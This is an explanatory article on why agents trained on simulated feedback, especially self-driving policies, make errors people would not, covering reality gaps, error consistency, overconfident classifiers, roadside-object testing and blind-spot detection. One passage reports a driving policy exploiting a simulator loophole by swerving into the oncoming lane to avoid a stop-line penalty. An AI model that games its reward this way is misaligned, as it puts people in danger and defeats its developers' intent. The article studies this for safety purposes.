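# Why agents trained on simulated feedback make errors no human would make

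## Simulated feedback and errors unlike human ones

Simulated feedback is any reward, label or correction that a learning program gets from a virtual environment or from another model instead of from the physical world. Developers of robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs depend on it, since real experience is slow and costly to gather and some of it is dangerous. Its weakness is that it can correct only those mistakes that the virtual environment is able to produce and score. A program with no other training may therefore enter the physical world with errors that a person would not make, such as braking for a drifting plastic bag as if it were a pedestrian, and may make them with high confidence. (Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. It need not match how often the model is right.)

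### The training loop

Most of these programs learn by trial and error, through a method called reinforcement learning. An agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number rating the outcome. Its policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. After each round of experience, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

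In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving policy this way on a digital map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to eventually run it on a real car. Ten times a second, each simulated car receives the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects, the nearest 200 pieces of road, the colour of the traffic lights and the next points on its route. The policy picks one of thirteen steering angles and one of seven accelerations. The simulator then moves the car and calculates its reward, adding 0.25 for reaching a point on the route and making deductions for harsh acceleration, crossing a stop line while its light is red, and collisions. The deduction for hitting another vehicle is $C(1 + 0.1v)$, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second and $C$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that differs from car to car, so that the traffic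 includes both reckless and careful drivers. With $C$ at 1, the deduction for a crash at 10 metres per second is 2, which equals the reward for reaching eight points on the route.

After a batch of such steps, the algorithm slightly raises the probability of the choices that led to more reward than expected and slightly lowers that of the others, and the cycle starts again. One of the team's two models went through 630 years' worth of driving in 8–10 days on a single graphics processor. The policy learns only that crossing a certain line at a certain moment loses points, because nothing in the loop explains what a red light is for.

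A real car's software must first work out from cameras and other sensors what is around it (perception), then decide what to do (planning). The Tartu simulator skips perception and gives the policy the true position, size and speed of each object, so training never includes a misread object and cannot prepare the policy for one. On the road, a car with faultless planning can still brake for no reason if perception mistakenly detects a pedestrian. Perception and planning are harder to separate in end-to-end systems, where a single learned model turns camera images into driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a way to train such a model on simulated images.

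### Where simulated feedback comes from

In a hand-built simulator, programmers write down the physics, the roads and the scoring, and whatever they leave out is missing from the training. In the Tartu team's early experiments, the cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could hold, because the simulator had no limit on tyre grip until the team added one. Builders also have to choose between speed and realism. CARLA, a driving simulator with photorealistic scenes, runs too slowly for very large training runs, while the fast simulators reduce traffic to boxes moving along lines.

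A learned world model replaces the hand-written rules with a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced one that generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo adapted the model from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos.

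Self-play means training an agent on games or encounters with copies of itself. It can run inside a hand-built simulator, as in Tartu, where one policy drives all the moving cars. According to *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on driving simulation, self-play is appealing because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder exercises. But the agent adapts to partners like itself. *SPACeR* (2025), also on driving, names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

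Simulated feedback can also come from labels made by a model, without a virtual world. The model labels some data, which may be real pictures, and then it or its successor trains on those pseudo-labels as if they were correct. This is not always harmful. BLIP, a model that relates images to text, learned partly from machine-written captions. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that these captions may be why BLIP's errors stayed comparatively human-like as pictures became more distorted.

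Researchers and companies use simulation mostly for practical reasons. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), points out that a simulator can run thousands of robots at once and faster than real time, protects the hardware and the people around it, and lets researchers repeat an experiment exactly. In driving, simulation can also supply rare events. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026, compared with billions of miles in simulation, and the company justifies its world model by arguing that even a fleet of that size will almost never record a tornado or an elephant in the road.

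### Reality gap and distribution shift

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Aljalbout and colleagues divide it mainly into a dynamics gap, which concerns what happens after an action (real joints bend, and a battery weakens under load), and a perception gap, which concerns what the sensors report. They keep it apart from the performance gap, which belongs to a particular policy $\pi$:

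$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Here $J$ is the total reward that the policy can expect in each environment, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The distinction matters because every simulator is imperfect, but a policy that tolerates the differences will still transfer. One way to get such a policy is to vary the simulator during training. The Tartu team randomly changed how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, by up to 10% either way, and withheld the values from the policy. Without that variation, their models made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA. Other policies do very well in simulation by "abusing modeling inaccuracies", in the survey's words, and then fail on a real machine.

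Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the situations a model trained on and those it encounters later. A reality gap is one cause, but distribution shift can also occur without a simulator. For example, a self-driving car trained only on recordings from a desert city will encounter a shift the first time it drives in snow.

### Measuring how far errors differ from human ones

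A human-unlike error is a mistake on an input that people handle easily and almost unanimously, such as confidently taking a dog for a cat. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026), which gives that example, credits the formal idea to Baeza-Yates and Estévez-Almenzar and cites studies in which people reacted much more negatively to unnatural mistakes. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes an older case. Researchers added an elephant to a picture of a room and ran an object detector on the result. The detector sometimes called the elephant a sheep and sometimes missed it completely. It also mistook a chair for a couch and overlooked a row of books it had found before, even when the elephant was nowhere near them.

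Anecdotes like this do not show how common such errors are, and accuracy does not show it either, since a person and a model can each get 80% right while failing on quite different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency. It starts from the share of images on which two observers agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong ($c_{\text{obs}}$), and compares it with the share on which they would agree by chance ($c_{\text{exp}}$), given their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$:

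$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a model each classify the same 100 images, and each gets 80 right. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to agree on a fraction $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ of the images. Now suppose both are wrong on 8 images and both are right on 68. They then agree on 0.76 of the images, so $\kappa = (0.76 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.25$. $\kappa$ would be 1 if they failed on the same 20 images, and 0 if they shared only 4 failures, the number expected by chance.

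Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to image-recognition networks and to people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. One test used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. $\kappa$ was 0.331 between people, but only 0.068, barely above chance, between people and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. The networks therefore tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, and on different pictures from people. All the networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs, so the result did not involve a simulator.

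The gap has since narrowed, at least on some pictures. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, took 80 black silhouettes from the same body of experiments, with the answers that ten people had given, and ran 45 models on them. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those matched the consistency between one person and another (0.489), led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6; the other thirty reached a median of 78% of it. Silhouettes were already the most favourable case for the networks of 2020, though, and 80 images is a small sample for a noisy statistic. (How noisy is the subject of *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025).)

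The newest comparison, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used 960 two-choice questions about pictures and 20 models that handle both images and text. When people could read the question first and look for as long as they liked, one participant's consistency with the majority of the others was 0.63. The best match between any model and people was about 0.4. Viewing conditions mattered a great deal. Of the 20 models, 13 were more accurate than people who had seen the picture for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people with unlimited time. Viewing conditions may also explain some of the difference between human and machine errors. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the test pictures before showing them to a strong network. Its consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, against 0.43 between people,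 while its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. They argue that blurring removes fine detail that the network had been relying on and that the human eye cannot take in during such a short look.

A low $\kappa$ is weaker evidence of human-unlike errors than it may seem, because $\kappa$ also falls when a model succeeds where people fail. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible consistency with people drops towards zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. For errors in the narrow sense, it is better to count the questions that people find easy and models miss. Kang and colleagues found 518 questions that people answered correctly with unlimited time, and only two of these were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. Few pictures, then, are easy for people but hard for nearly every good model. Each model still has misses of its own, and these matter in a car because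 it relies on a single perception system.

### Simulation, missing experience or learning method

When a trained system makes an error of this kind, the cause can be the simulation, gaps that any training data would have, or the learning method. The Tartu policies show that all three can occur in a single project. When Sisask and colleagues tested the policies in CARLA, they ran many red lights, and the team inspected 110 of these violations by hand. In about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA penalised that but the training simulator did not, so the likely cause is a mismatch between the two simulators.

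The policies also tended to stop halfway through tight turns, even when the car had room to continue. The team guesses that the Tartu map had no turns like these. If so, the simulator is hardly at fault, since a car trained on real recordings of Tartu would have had no examples of such turns either.

The remaining 16% of the red-light violations are harder to attribute to a single cause. In the training simulator, a stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction, and the policy had learned to drive around it by swinging into the oncoming lane. The simulator created this loophole, but the policy exploited it because it was trained only to maximise reward. A program that learned by copying human drivers would have had few examples of the manoeuvre to copy. The error alone often doesn't show which cause is responsible, but if a system that learned the same task from real recordings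 makes the same mistake, a better simulator is unlikely to be enough to fix it.

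## The plastic bag taken for a pedestrian

The car that brakes for a drifting plastic bag is a teaching example. Shie Mannor, who co-leads a machine-learning centre at the Technion in Israel, used a version of it in a lecture on the limits of reinforcement learning, which the Technion summarised in *Why are autonomous cars afraid of flying plastic bags?* (2022). Mannor said that programs had beaten experts at backgammon, chess and Go, but that driving depends on distinctions people make without effort. Computers could not yet tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag, Mannor said, whereas a human driver can recognise a pedestrian and knows that a bag flying in front of the car is no reason to swerve into the next lane.

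Mannor's version concerns swerving. The Technion's summary mentions no actual incident, and none of the studies discussed below documents a simulation-trained car taking a bag for a pedestrian. Mannor also thought self-driving cars were still a long way off, but Waymo's cars have since logged miles without a driver. The example is still useful because it is small enough to work through completely, and researchers have studied most of its steps separately.

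### How a bag can score 95%

Suppose a car's camera software sorts every object into one of three classes: pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. For each object, a neural network calculates one score $s_k$ per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A bag drifts across the road at about the height of a child, and the network gives it scores of 6 for pedestrian, 3 for cyclist and 1 for vehicle. Since $e^6 \approx 403.4$, $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the total is about 426.2, and the probabilities are roughly 95%, 5% and 1%. The bag belongs to none of the three classes, but the formula divides all the probability among them.

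The 95% depends only on how far the score for "pedestrian" is above the other two. If we subtract 10 from every score, giving −4, −7 and −9, the percentages stay the same. So an object that strongly resembles a pedestrian and an object that resembles nothing in the training data can get the same confidence. Most detectors can also report that there is no relevant object, but this only helps if the bag looks more like the empty road in the training pictures than like a person.

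Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that a very common type of network has a more general problem. Its basic unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

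Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, because the regions are finite in number and convex. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit. With two classes and a lead that grows by 1 per step, confidence reaches 99.995% ten steps after a tie. The proof covers almost every starting input and requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the final region.

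A camera image can't grow like this, because pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. The team also tested a network on unfamiliar images, which is closer to the case of the bag. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of those kinds, but also 80% on pictures of house numbers, 76% on photographs from a related collection with other categories, and 83% on smoothed random noise. Ideally, its confidence on the unfamiliar images would have been near 10%, which means giving each of the ten kinds about the same probability. Some classifiers do behave that way. Hein and colleagues proved that in a radial basis function network, an older design whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, the probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

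The CIFAR-10 network learned from real photographs. Overconfidence about unfamiliar objects therefore doesn't require a simulator.

### Why the car would brake even when unsure

High confidence isn't necessary for the error. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is a person, and suppose that hitting a person costs 1,000 and braking needlessly costs 1. Driving on then has an expected cost of $1000p$ and braking has an expected cost of $1-p$, so braking is cheaper whenever

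$$p > \frac{1}{1001} \approx 0.1\%.$$

A 1% chance that the bag is a person is ten times that threshold. Hein and colleagues describe an ideal in which a classifier gives all classes equal probability when the input is unfamiliar. Even then, our bag would have a 33% chance of being a pedestrian, and the car would brake. The car would drive on only if it had positive evidence that the object was harmless.

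These costs are invented, and needless braking can be dangerous. Choe, Wu and colleagues (2023) warn in *HazardNet*, an Nvidia paper on detecting debris, that harsh braking for a false detection on a highway can cause severe accidents with nearby vehicles. If we raise the cost of needless braking to 50, the threshold rises to 4.8%, still far below 33%. A real car also has milder options, such as easing off for a moment while more camera frames arrive, as a careful person might.

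A simulator determines which mistakes are penalised during training. If it contains pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles but no bags, leaves or newspapers, two policies that differ only in whether they brake for bags will earn the same reward, so training won't favour either one. How the trained policy responds to its first real bag depends on how it generalises from the objects it has encountered. If braking was the right response to every object that appeared in its lane, it will probably brake for the bag too.

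Recordings of real streets are somewhat better in this respect. They contain some litter, and human labellers mark pedestrians but leave most litter unmarked, so a detector is penalised for reporting a bag as a pedestrian. But this correction is weak if bags are rare. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) argue that covering every possible road condition is in principle very hard, partly because collecting and labelling real data takes so much time and money. They add that synthetic data, the obvious substitute, can make performance on real roads worse.

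### What people use instead

Vassilev and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar objects cause trouble because vision models do not generalise as well as people. A person who sees the bag can draw on years of handling similar things. The bag is thin and crumples easily, so it must be light. It rises off the road and changes direction with the gusts, as the leaves around it do, and pedestrians don't move like that. The driver doesn't need to identify it to conclude that nothing much will happen if the car hits it, because the same is true of a sheet of newspaper or a piece of packing foam.

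That conclusion is about what happens in a collision, which a list of classes doesn't include. An agent could learn it in a simulator, but the simulator would need light objects that move in simulated wind and a collision penalty that depends on mass. In the Tartu simulator, the penalty for hitting another vehicle doesn't depend on mass.

The car's sensors supply some of the same evidence. Danny Atsmon, head of the simulator company Cognata, lists their weaknesses in MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded*: lidar can't sense glass, radar mainly senses metal, and images can fool a camera. Cognata's researchers had found that recognition software mistook a picture of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. Lidar is a good check against this mistake because it would show a flat surface.

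The bag is harder to identify. A camera records its colour and texture and, over several frames, its movement. Lidar measures its distance and rough outline, but a light object and a heavy one of the same shape can look much alike. Radar would get only a faint echo, which makes a car unlikely but is weaker evidence against a person, who also reflects far less than a car. No sensor measures weight directly, so the software has to infer it from material and movement. It will learn to do so only if its training rewards distinguishing light objects from heavy ones.

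### Bins, benches and pine trees

In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary roadside objects can mislead a driving system. They ran Apollo, an open-source system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. Their search program, TrashFuzz, had to follow twelve rules when placing bins, benches, trees and hydrants. The team took these rules from Singapore's street and greenery guidelines and from the advice of waste companies. Bins, for example, had to stay off the road and at least half a metre from other objects. Only 1.6% of random layouts with seven objects satisfied all twelve rules.

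TrashFuzz starts with a random layout, changes one object at a time and repeats the drive, measuring how close the car comes to breaking a traffic law. If the limit is 100 km/h and the car reaches 90, the margin is 10. TrashFuzz then starts the next round from the change that had the largest effect. Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws tested, mostly by hesitating or failing to proceed. One arrangement of bins overloaded the part of the software that reads traffic lights, and Apollo mistook a red light for green.

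Sun and colleagues also divided the laws into 82 separate ways of breaking them. Apollo broke the laws in an average of 7 of these ways with no added objects, 13.25 with one and 19.75 with seven. Adding objects clearly increased the number of violations, but the average without them was already about a third of the average with seven.

Some of the mistakes closely resemble the one in our example. Apollo waited for a bin it had taken for a pedestrian, and it sometimes merged two neighbouring bins into a single vehicle. When the team checked fifteen objects individually, Apollo misread five bins and two benches in at least some positions, and it sometimes took each of the five bins for a vehicle. It always ignored the other eight objects, including a hydrant, three trees, a shopping cart and, contrary to our example, a trash bag. The trash bag wasn't drifting in the wind, though, and Apollo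 might treat one that was differently.

The team ran a smaller check on Autoware, another open-source system, in CARLA. Of ten objects placed at random, Autoware misidentified at least nine in some positions. It took a bin, a mailbox and a pine tree for pedestrians, a chair and a parasol for bicycles, and a bench, a fence, a stall and a sign for vehicles. In other positions it ignored most of them. The team recorded which mistakes occurred but not how often, so we can't use these results to estimate the number of false alarms per mile.

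Whether simulated feedback caused these errors depends on what the perception models learned from. Sun and colleagues do not name the models that ran, but the likely candidates suggest that they learned from real recordings. Apollo's *Camera Perception* describes a new camera model for version 7.0, the version they tested. Baidu trained that model on recordings from Waymo's cars. Apollo's *Lidar Perception* describes a new lidar model and gives its results on KITTI, a set of real recordings from Germany. Its average precision there was 74–86% for cars but only about 42–51% for pedestrians, depending on difficulty. Average precision reflects both how many of the objects a model finds and how many of its detections are correct.

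But both models were optional. According to Apollo's *Releases*, an older lidar network called CNNSeg remained the default until version 9.0. A user's question titled *lidar apollo cnn seg detect* suggests that the tested version of Autoware also offered Baidu's detector. Another Autoware user, in *Training pointpillars and create rpn.onnx and pfe.onnx files*, worked from a model whose name indicates training on KITTI. Both systems were therefore probably trained on real data, but this isn't established. If they were, they mistook the bins for pedestrians without any simulated feedback in training.

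The test was run in a simulator, so a model that learned from real camera images may misread a bin because the simulator draws bins badly. *Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (2023), a review of open-source driving simulators, compares CARLA's images with real ones and concludes that the gap may make existing simulators unsuitable for training or testing robust perception. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, also considered perception particularly difficult to test, and said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. The sensor data looked normal to Sun and colleagues, and each error recurred at least three times. That makes a random glitch unlikely, but a systematic rendering fault would recur too. A test with real bins on a closed road would show whether the fault lies in the model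 or the rendering.

### When the planner is at fault

A car can also stop for a harmless object that it has perceived correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in the planning software of Apollo and Autoware. They defined situations in which an object should not change the car's decision, such as a cardboard box lying completely off the road. Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, then moved objects within those limits and used measurements from inside the planning code to find positions where the car changed its decision anyway. It found nine flaws. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

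One flaw in Apollo involves only simple arithmetic. To decide whether a lane is blocked, the software starts with the lane's edges as the boundaries of the free space and checks every stationary obstacle nearby. If a line 0.4 metres from the obstacle is further in than the current boundary, the software moves the boundary there. If the remaining width is less than 2.11 metres, the car's default width, it declares the lane blocked.

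Suppose a lane is 2.7 metres wide, with a box standing 10 centimetres outside it on each side. Each boundary moves inwards by 30 centimetres, leaving 2.1 metres, and the car stops. The boxes are actually 2.9 metres apart, so the car would have had almost 40 centimetres to spare on either side. Most people would drive on, perhaps a little more slowly.

The system in this example misread nothing, and its rule did not come from simulation or learning. Wan and colleagues note that planning in such systems generally consists of hand-written logic. Wan, quoted by UC Irvine (2022), explains that designers make the planner cautious for good reason but the software can end up "overly conservative". The team attributes this partly to the damage a single fatal crash can do to a company, which is the same imbalance in consequences as in the calculation above.

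The flaw also limits what better perception can achieve. The rule, as Wan and colleagues print it, does not depend on the type of obstacle, so a cardboard box has the same effect as a concrete block of the same size. Correctly labelling our plastic bag would not help if the planner used this rule. This also makes it hard for an outside observer to tell whether the detector or the planner caused a real robotaxi to stop needlessly.

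### Possible remedies

The obvious fix is to add a class for unknown objects. Researchers call the general task open-set or out-of-distribution detection, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reviews many attempts at it. A simple version treats any object with a confidence score below a threshold as unfamiliar.

A confidence threshold works poorly when unfamiliar objects get high scores. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues also accepted 78% of house numbers and 72% of photographs from a related collection. The team then added noise images to the training and penalised the network for being confident about them or slightly altered versions of them. The network then accepted only 12% of the house numbers, but its acceptance of the related photographs fell only to 71%.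 A plastic bag on a street is probably more like the related photographs, because it appears in a familiar scene and is roughly the size of a familiar object.

Vassilev and colleagues estimate uncertainty differently. They run five detectors on the same scene and use the spread of the detectors' probabilities as a rough measure. But all five learned from the same collection of real photographs, and the comparisons in the previous section showed that networks with similar training often fail on the same pictures. The five detectors could therefore easily agree that the bag is a person.

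Even with a perfect unknown class, the planner would still have to decide whether to brake. A car that brakes for every unknown object will still brake for the plastic bag, and one that drives through them all will eventually hit a fallen ladder. Apollo could already report unknown objects in the TrashFuzz tests, and did so when a bin stood next to a bench.

Occupancy detection estimates which parts of the surrounding space are filled, without identifying the objects that fill them, and the planner keeps the vehicle out of those parts. Apollo lists an upgraded occupancy system among the features of version 11.0. The method should reduce misses, since a mattress on the road takes up space whether or not the training data included mattresses. But a plastic bag takes up space too, so occupancy detection alone doesn't prevent this false alarm. It would have to be combined with an estimate of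 the object's weight or hardness.

Developers can also add the missing objects to the training data, though early results with purely simulated data were poor. *Augmented LiDAR Simulator for Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports a detection rate of 29.28% for a lidar detector trained on simulation alone. Simulated data did help when the team then fine-tuned the model on real data.

Choe and colleagues rendered 20 models of common debris, such as tyres, rocks and mattresses, and pasted them into about 5,000 real road photographs, always on the ground and in or near the car's path. They then tested their detector on about 3,000 photographs of other kinds of real debris, including trash bags, which they had laid out on private roads.

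| Training data | Score on synthetic debris | Score on real debris |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic debris in real photographs | 97.79% | 35.42% |
| Real debris | 4.22% | 76.36% |
| Both | 97.13% | 80.53% |

The scores are mean average precision, on the same principle as the lidar scores above. The drop from 97.79% to 35.42% is a reality gap, but the model trained on real photographs did not generalise well either. Choe and colleagues think it adapted too closely to the few places where they had staged the debris. Combining the two sources gave the best result on real debris.

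The model trained only on synthetic debris also differed from a person in doing worst on the debris that was easiest to see. It scored 35% on debris that looked small in the picture and 41% on medium-sized debris, but only 6% on the largest, because the team had concentrated on distant objects and included few close ones.

HazardNet might not help with the plastic bag, however. Its false-alarm rate was below 0.06%, but it defines a trash bag on the road as a hazard, so detecting one counts as a success. Training on such data makes a car better at noticing bags but does not teach it that it can drive through them. To teach that, the synthetic debris would need a second label showing whether a car must avoid an object or can safely hit it.

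Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, could supply that distinction without special labels, because ordinary text contains plenty of information about what bags are made of and how little they weigh. The comparison by Kang and colleagues showed that these models are also good at easy pictures. No one has yet applied TrashFuzz to such a model. Sun and colleagues expect a test to need different tricks, such as misleading text in the scene.

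Speed is a further constraint. Vassilev and colleagues calculate stopping distance in metres as

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f},$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. At 48 km/h on dry asphalt, with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop, and every additional second of processing adds more than 13. A car that used a slow model to identify the bag would have to begin easing off before the answer arrived, and release the brake once the model had ruled out a person.

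## The ambulance taken for a large white car

The plastic bag on the road was unusual and caused a false alarm, but an agent can also miss something important because it looks ordinary to the agent. Suppose developers train a driving agent in a simulator with cars and trucks but no emergency vehicles. The agent registers each vehicle's size, colour, position and speed, but nothing that would distinguish an ambulance. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the agent registers another large white vehicle and keeps driving instead of pulling over.

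*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), the first direct formal study of such errors, opens with this example. The group, from MIT and Microsoft Research, published a follow-up in 2019 and an extended version in 2020.

### Why more simulation does not help

A blind spot, in the group's sense, is a region of the world where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment did not match reality. Their formal definition covers one cause, an incomplete description of the world. Let $s$ be a real situation, $O(s)$ what the agent observes of it, and $\pi(o)$ the action that its policy chooses for the observation $o$. Let $A(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in situation $s$, and 0 otherwise. Then $o$ is a blind spot if

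$$\exists\, s:\quad O(s) = o \ \text{ and } \ A(s, \pi(o)) = 1.$$

So "large white vehicle nearby" is a blind spot if driving on is unacceptable in even one of the real situations that look like this to the agent.

A policy can respond only to the observation. As long as an ambulance and a large white car produce the same observation, they get the same response, however long the training lasts. Suppose 1 in 200 large white vehicles is an ambulance, driving past one costs 100, and pulling over needlessly costs 1. The average costs per large white vehicle are

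$$\text{driving on: } \tfrac{1}{200} \times 100 = 0.5, \qquad \text{pulling over: } \tfrac{199}{200} \times 1 = 0.995.$$

Driving on is the best single action to take for all these vehicles, but it is wrong for every ambulance. If more than 1 in 101 of the vehicles were ambulances, pulling over would be the better choice, and the agent would be wrong about every ordinary car instead.

This calculation doesn't depend on simulation, so an agent with the same limited description of vehicles would settle on the same action after training on real roads. Whether a better simulator would help depends on why the agent can't tell the vehicles apart. Ramakrishnan (2019), in a doctoral thesis on this work, distinguishes agents that cannot observe a feature from agents that observe it but have learned to ignore it. Adding ambulances to the simulator would help an agent that ignores flashing lights, because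 training would then reward it for using them, but it wouldn't help an agent that lacks the sensor to detect them.

The agent also has no reason to be unsure. Methods that detect unfamiliar objects might catch a plastic bag, but they depend on a feature that makes the object look unfamiliar, and that feature is missing here.

### Learning to predict the errors

Since practice can't repair the policy, Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave it as it is and train a separate model to predict where it will fail. They first collect feedback from an "oracle", a person or another system that can see the whole situation. The oracle can correct the agent by interrupting when it is about to do something unacceptable. It can also demonstrate the task while the agent compares each of the oracle's actions with the one it would have chosen.

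A correction proves that the agent has a blind spot, but an agent that has received no corrections may still have one. In our example, an agent has a 61% chance of passing 100 large white vehicles without meeting an ambulance, and it must pass about 600 to have a 95% chance of meeting one. Demonstrations are harder to interpret than corrections because two different actions can both be acceptable. For example, the oracle might change lanes where staying in the same lane would have been fine.

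Each observation therefore receives a mixture of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels. A simple majority vote would label most blind spots safe. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, a summary from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), gives the example of an agent that acts correctly nine times out of ten. The researchers instead use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a form of expectation maximisation. It starts with a guess at which observations are blind spots, then estimates how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe observations each receive an "unacceptable" label. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each observation is a blind spot, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

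Suppose the current estimates are that 10% of observations are blind spots, that blind spots receive an "unacceptable" label 30% of the time, and that safe observations receive one 5% of the time. An observation with three "unacceptable" labels out of ten then has a probability of being a blind spot of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3^3 \times 0.7^7}{0.1 \times 0.3^3 \times 0.7^7 \;+\; 0.9 \times 0.05^3 \times 0.95^7} \approx 74\%,$$

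although a majority vote would have called it safe by seven to three. For corrections, the researchers set the rate for safe observations to zero, so a single correction settles the matter.

These probabilities cover only the observations the agent encountered while collecting feedback. To extend them to new observations, the team trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Because blind spots are rare, a classifier could score well by never predicting one, so the team repeats the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common. This inflates the predicted risk, and a calibration step compensates for it. The team holds back 30% of the data from training and uses it to choose a warning threshold that makes predicted blind spots as common as the algorithm had estimated. The agent then follows its old policy, but asks the oracle what to do wherever the predicted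 risk exceeds the threshold.

### Results in two games

The team tested the method on two video games, using one version of each as the simulator and an altered version as the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The altered version adds bad fruit, and the agent receives a penalty of 100 for being directly underneath it, but can't tell good fruit from bad. In Flappy Bird, a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. In the altered version, it should approach copper pipes low and steel pipes high, but the agent can't see what the pipes are made of. The oracle was also a program, which the team had trained on the altered game. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, and a lenient one objected only to more serious mistakes.

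When the team picked Catcher situations at random, expectation maximisation clearly beat both baselines, a majority vote and a classifier trained on all the raw labels. With demonstrations from a lenient oracle, it did no better than the majority vote. The result with demonstrations matters more, since nobody supervising a real machine would give feedback at random moments.

The table shows results with the lenient oracle. The F1 score combines the share of blind spots the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

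| Feedback | F1 on new situations, Catcher | Reward, Flappy Bird | How often the agent asked, Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent never asks) | – | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, counting every difference as an error | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, after the oracle reviews the differences | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| None (agent always asks) | – | 13 | 100% |

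With corrections, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14% of the time. But flying high at a copper pipe carries a penalty of 100, so a reward of −125 means the agent still made serious mistakes.

The type of feedback also determined which blind spots the agent could learn about. An expert demonstrator stays well away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain no examples from close by. Having the oracle review where the agent deviated from the demonstrations made things worse. The oracle judged the early deviations harmless, so the agent stopped asking for help at that stage, moved towards the danger and had no data about it when it got there. In Flappy Bird, this agent earned a lower reward than one that never asked.

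Corrections come from situations closer to the danger, but the oracle steps in before the agent reaches the most dangerous ones. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) therefore estimated where the agent would have gone next without the interruption and labelled those situations unacceptable too. This raised the reward in both games.

They also found that better predictions don't always lead to better behaviour. In one Catcher experiment, the demonstrator chose any acceptable action rather than always choosing the best one. The algorithm's accuracy at separating blind spots from safe observations rose from 48% to 93%, but the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10. The algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were, which raised the warning threshold, so the agent asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%.

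### When the person has blind spots too

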